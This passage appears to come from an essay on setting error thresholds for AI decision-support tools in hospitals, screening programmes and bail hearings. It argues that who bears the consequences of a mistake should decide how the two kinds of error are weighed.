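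Developers would supply the frontier and a threshold that others can adjust. Each hospital would measure its staff's unaided accuracy, then choose a default within the permitted range, ideally with patients involved. It would also have to look for missed corrections as hard as it looks for induced errors. Hospitals could follow the example of Penda Health's study, in which the software also recorded the alerts it didn't show.

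How far a doctor and patient may then depart from the default should depend on who bears the consequences. A patient deciding about surgery on her own tumour can reasonably choose her own threshold. A woman in a screening programme can refuse a follow-up test, but the programme has to decide how many tests it can offer. In a bail hearing, neither the judge nor the defendant should decide how to weigh the two mistakes, because other people may become victims of a crime and the defendant may lose his freedom. A legislature could state publicly how it weighs them, and trials could test whether the system does better than judges alone under that weighting.
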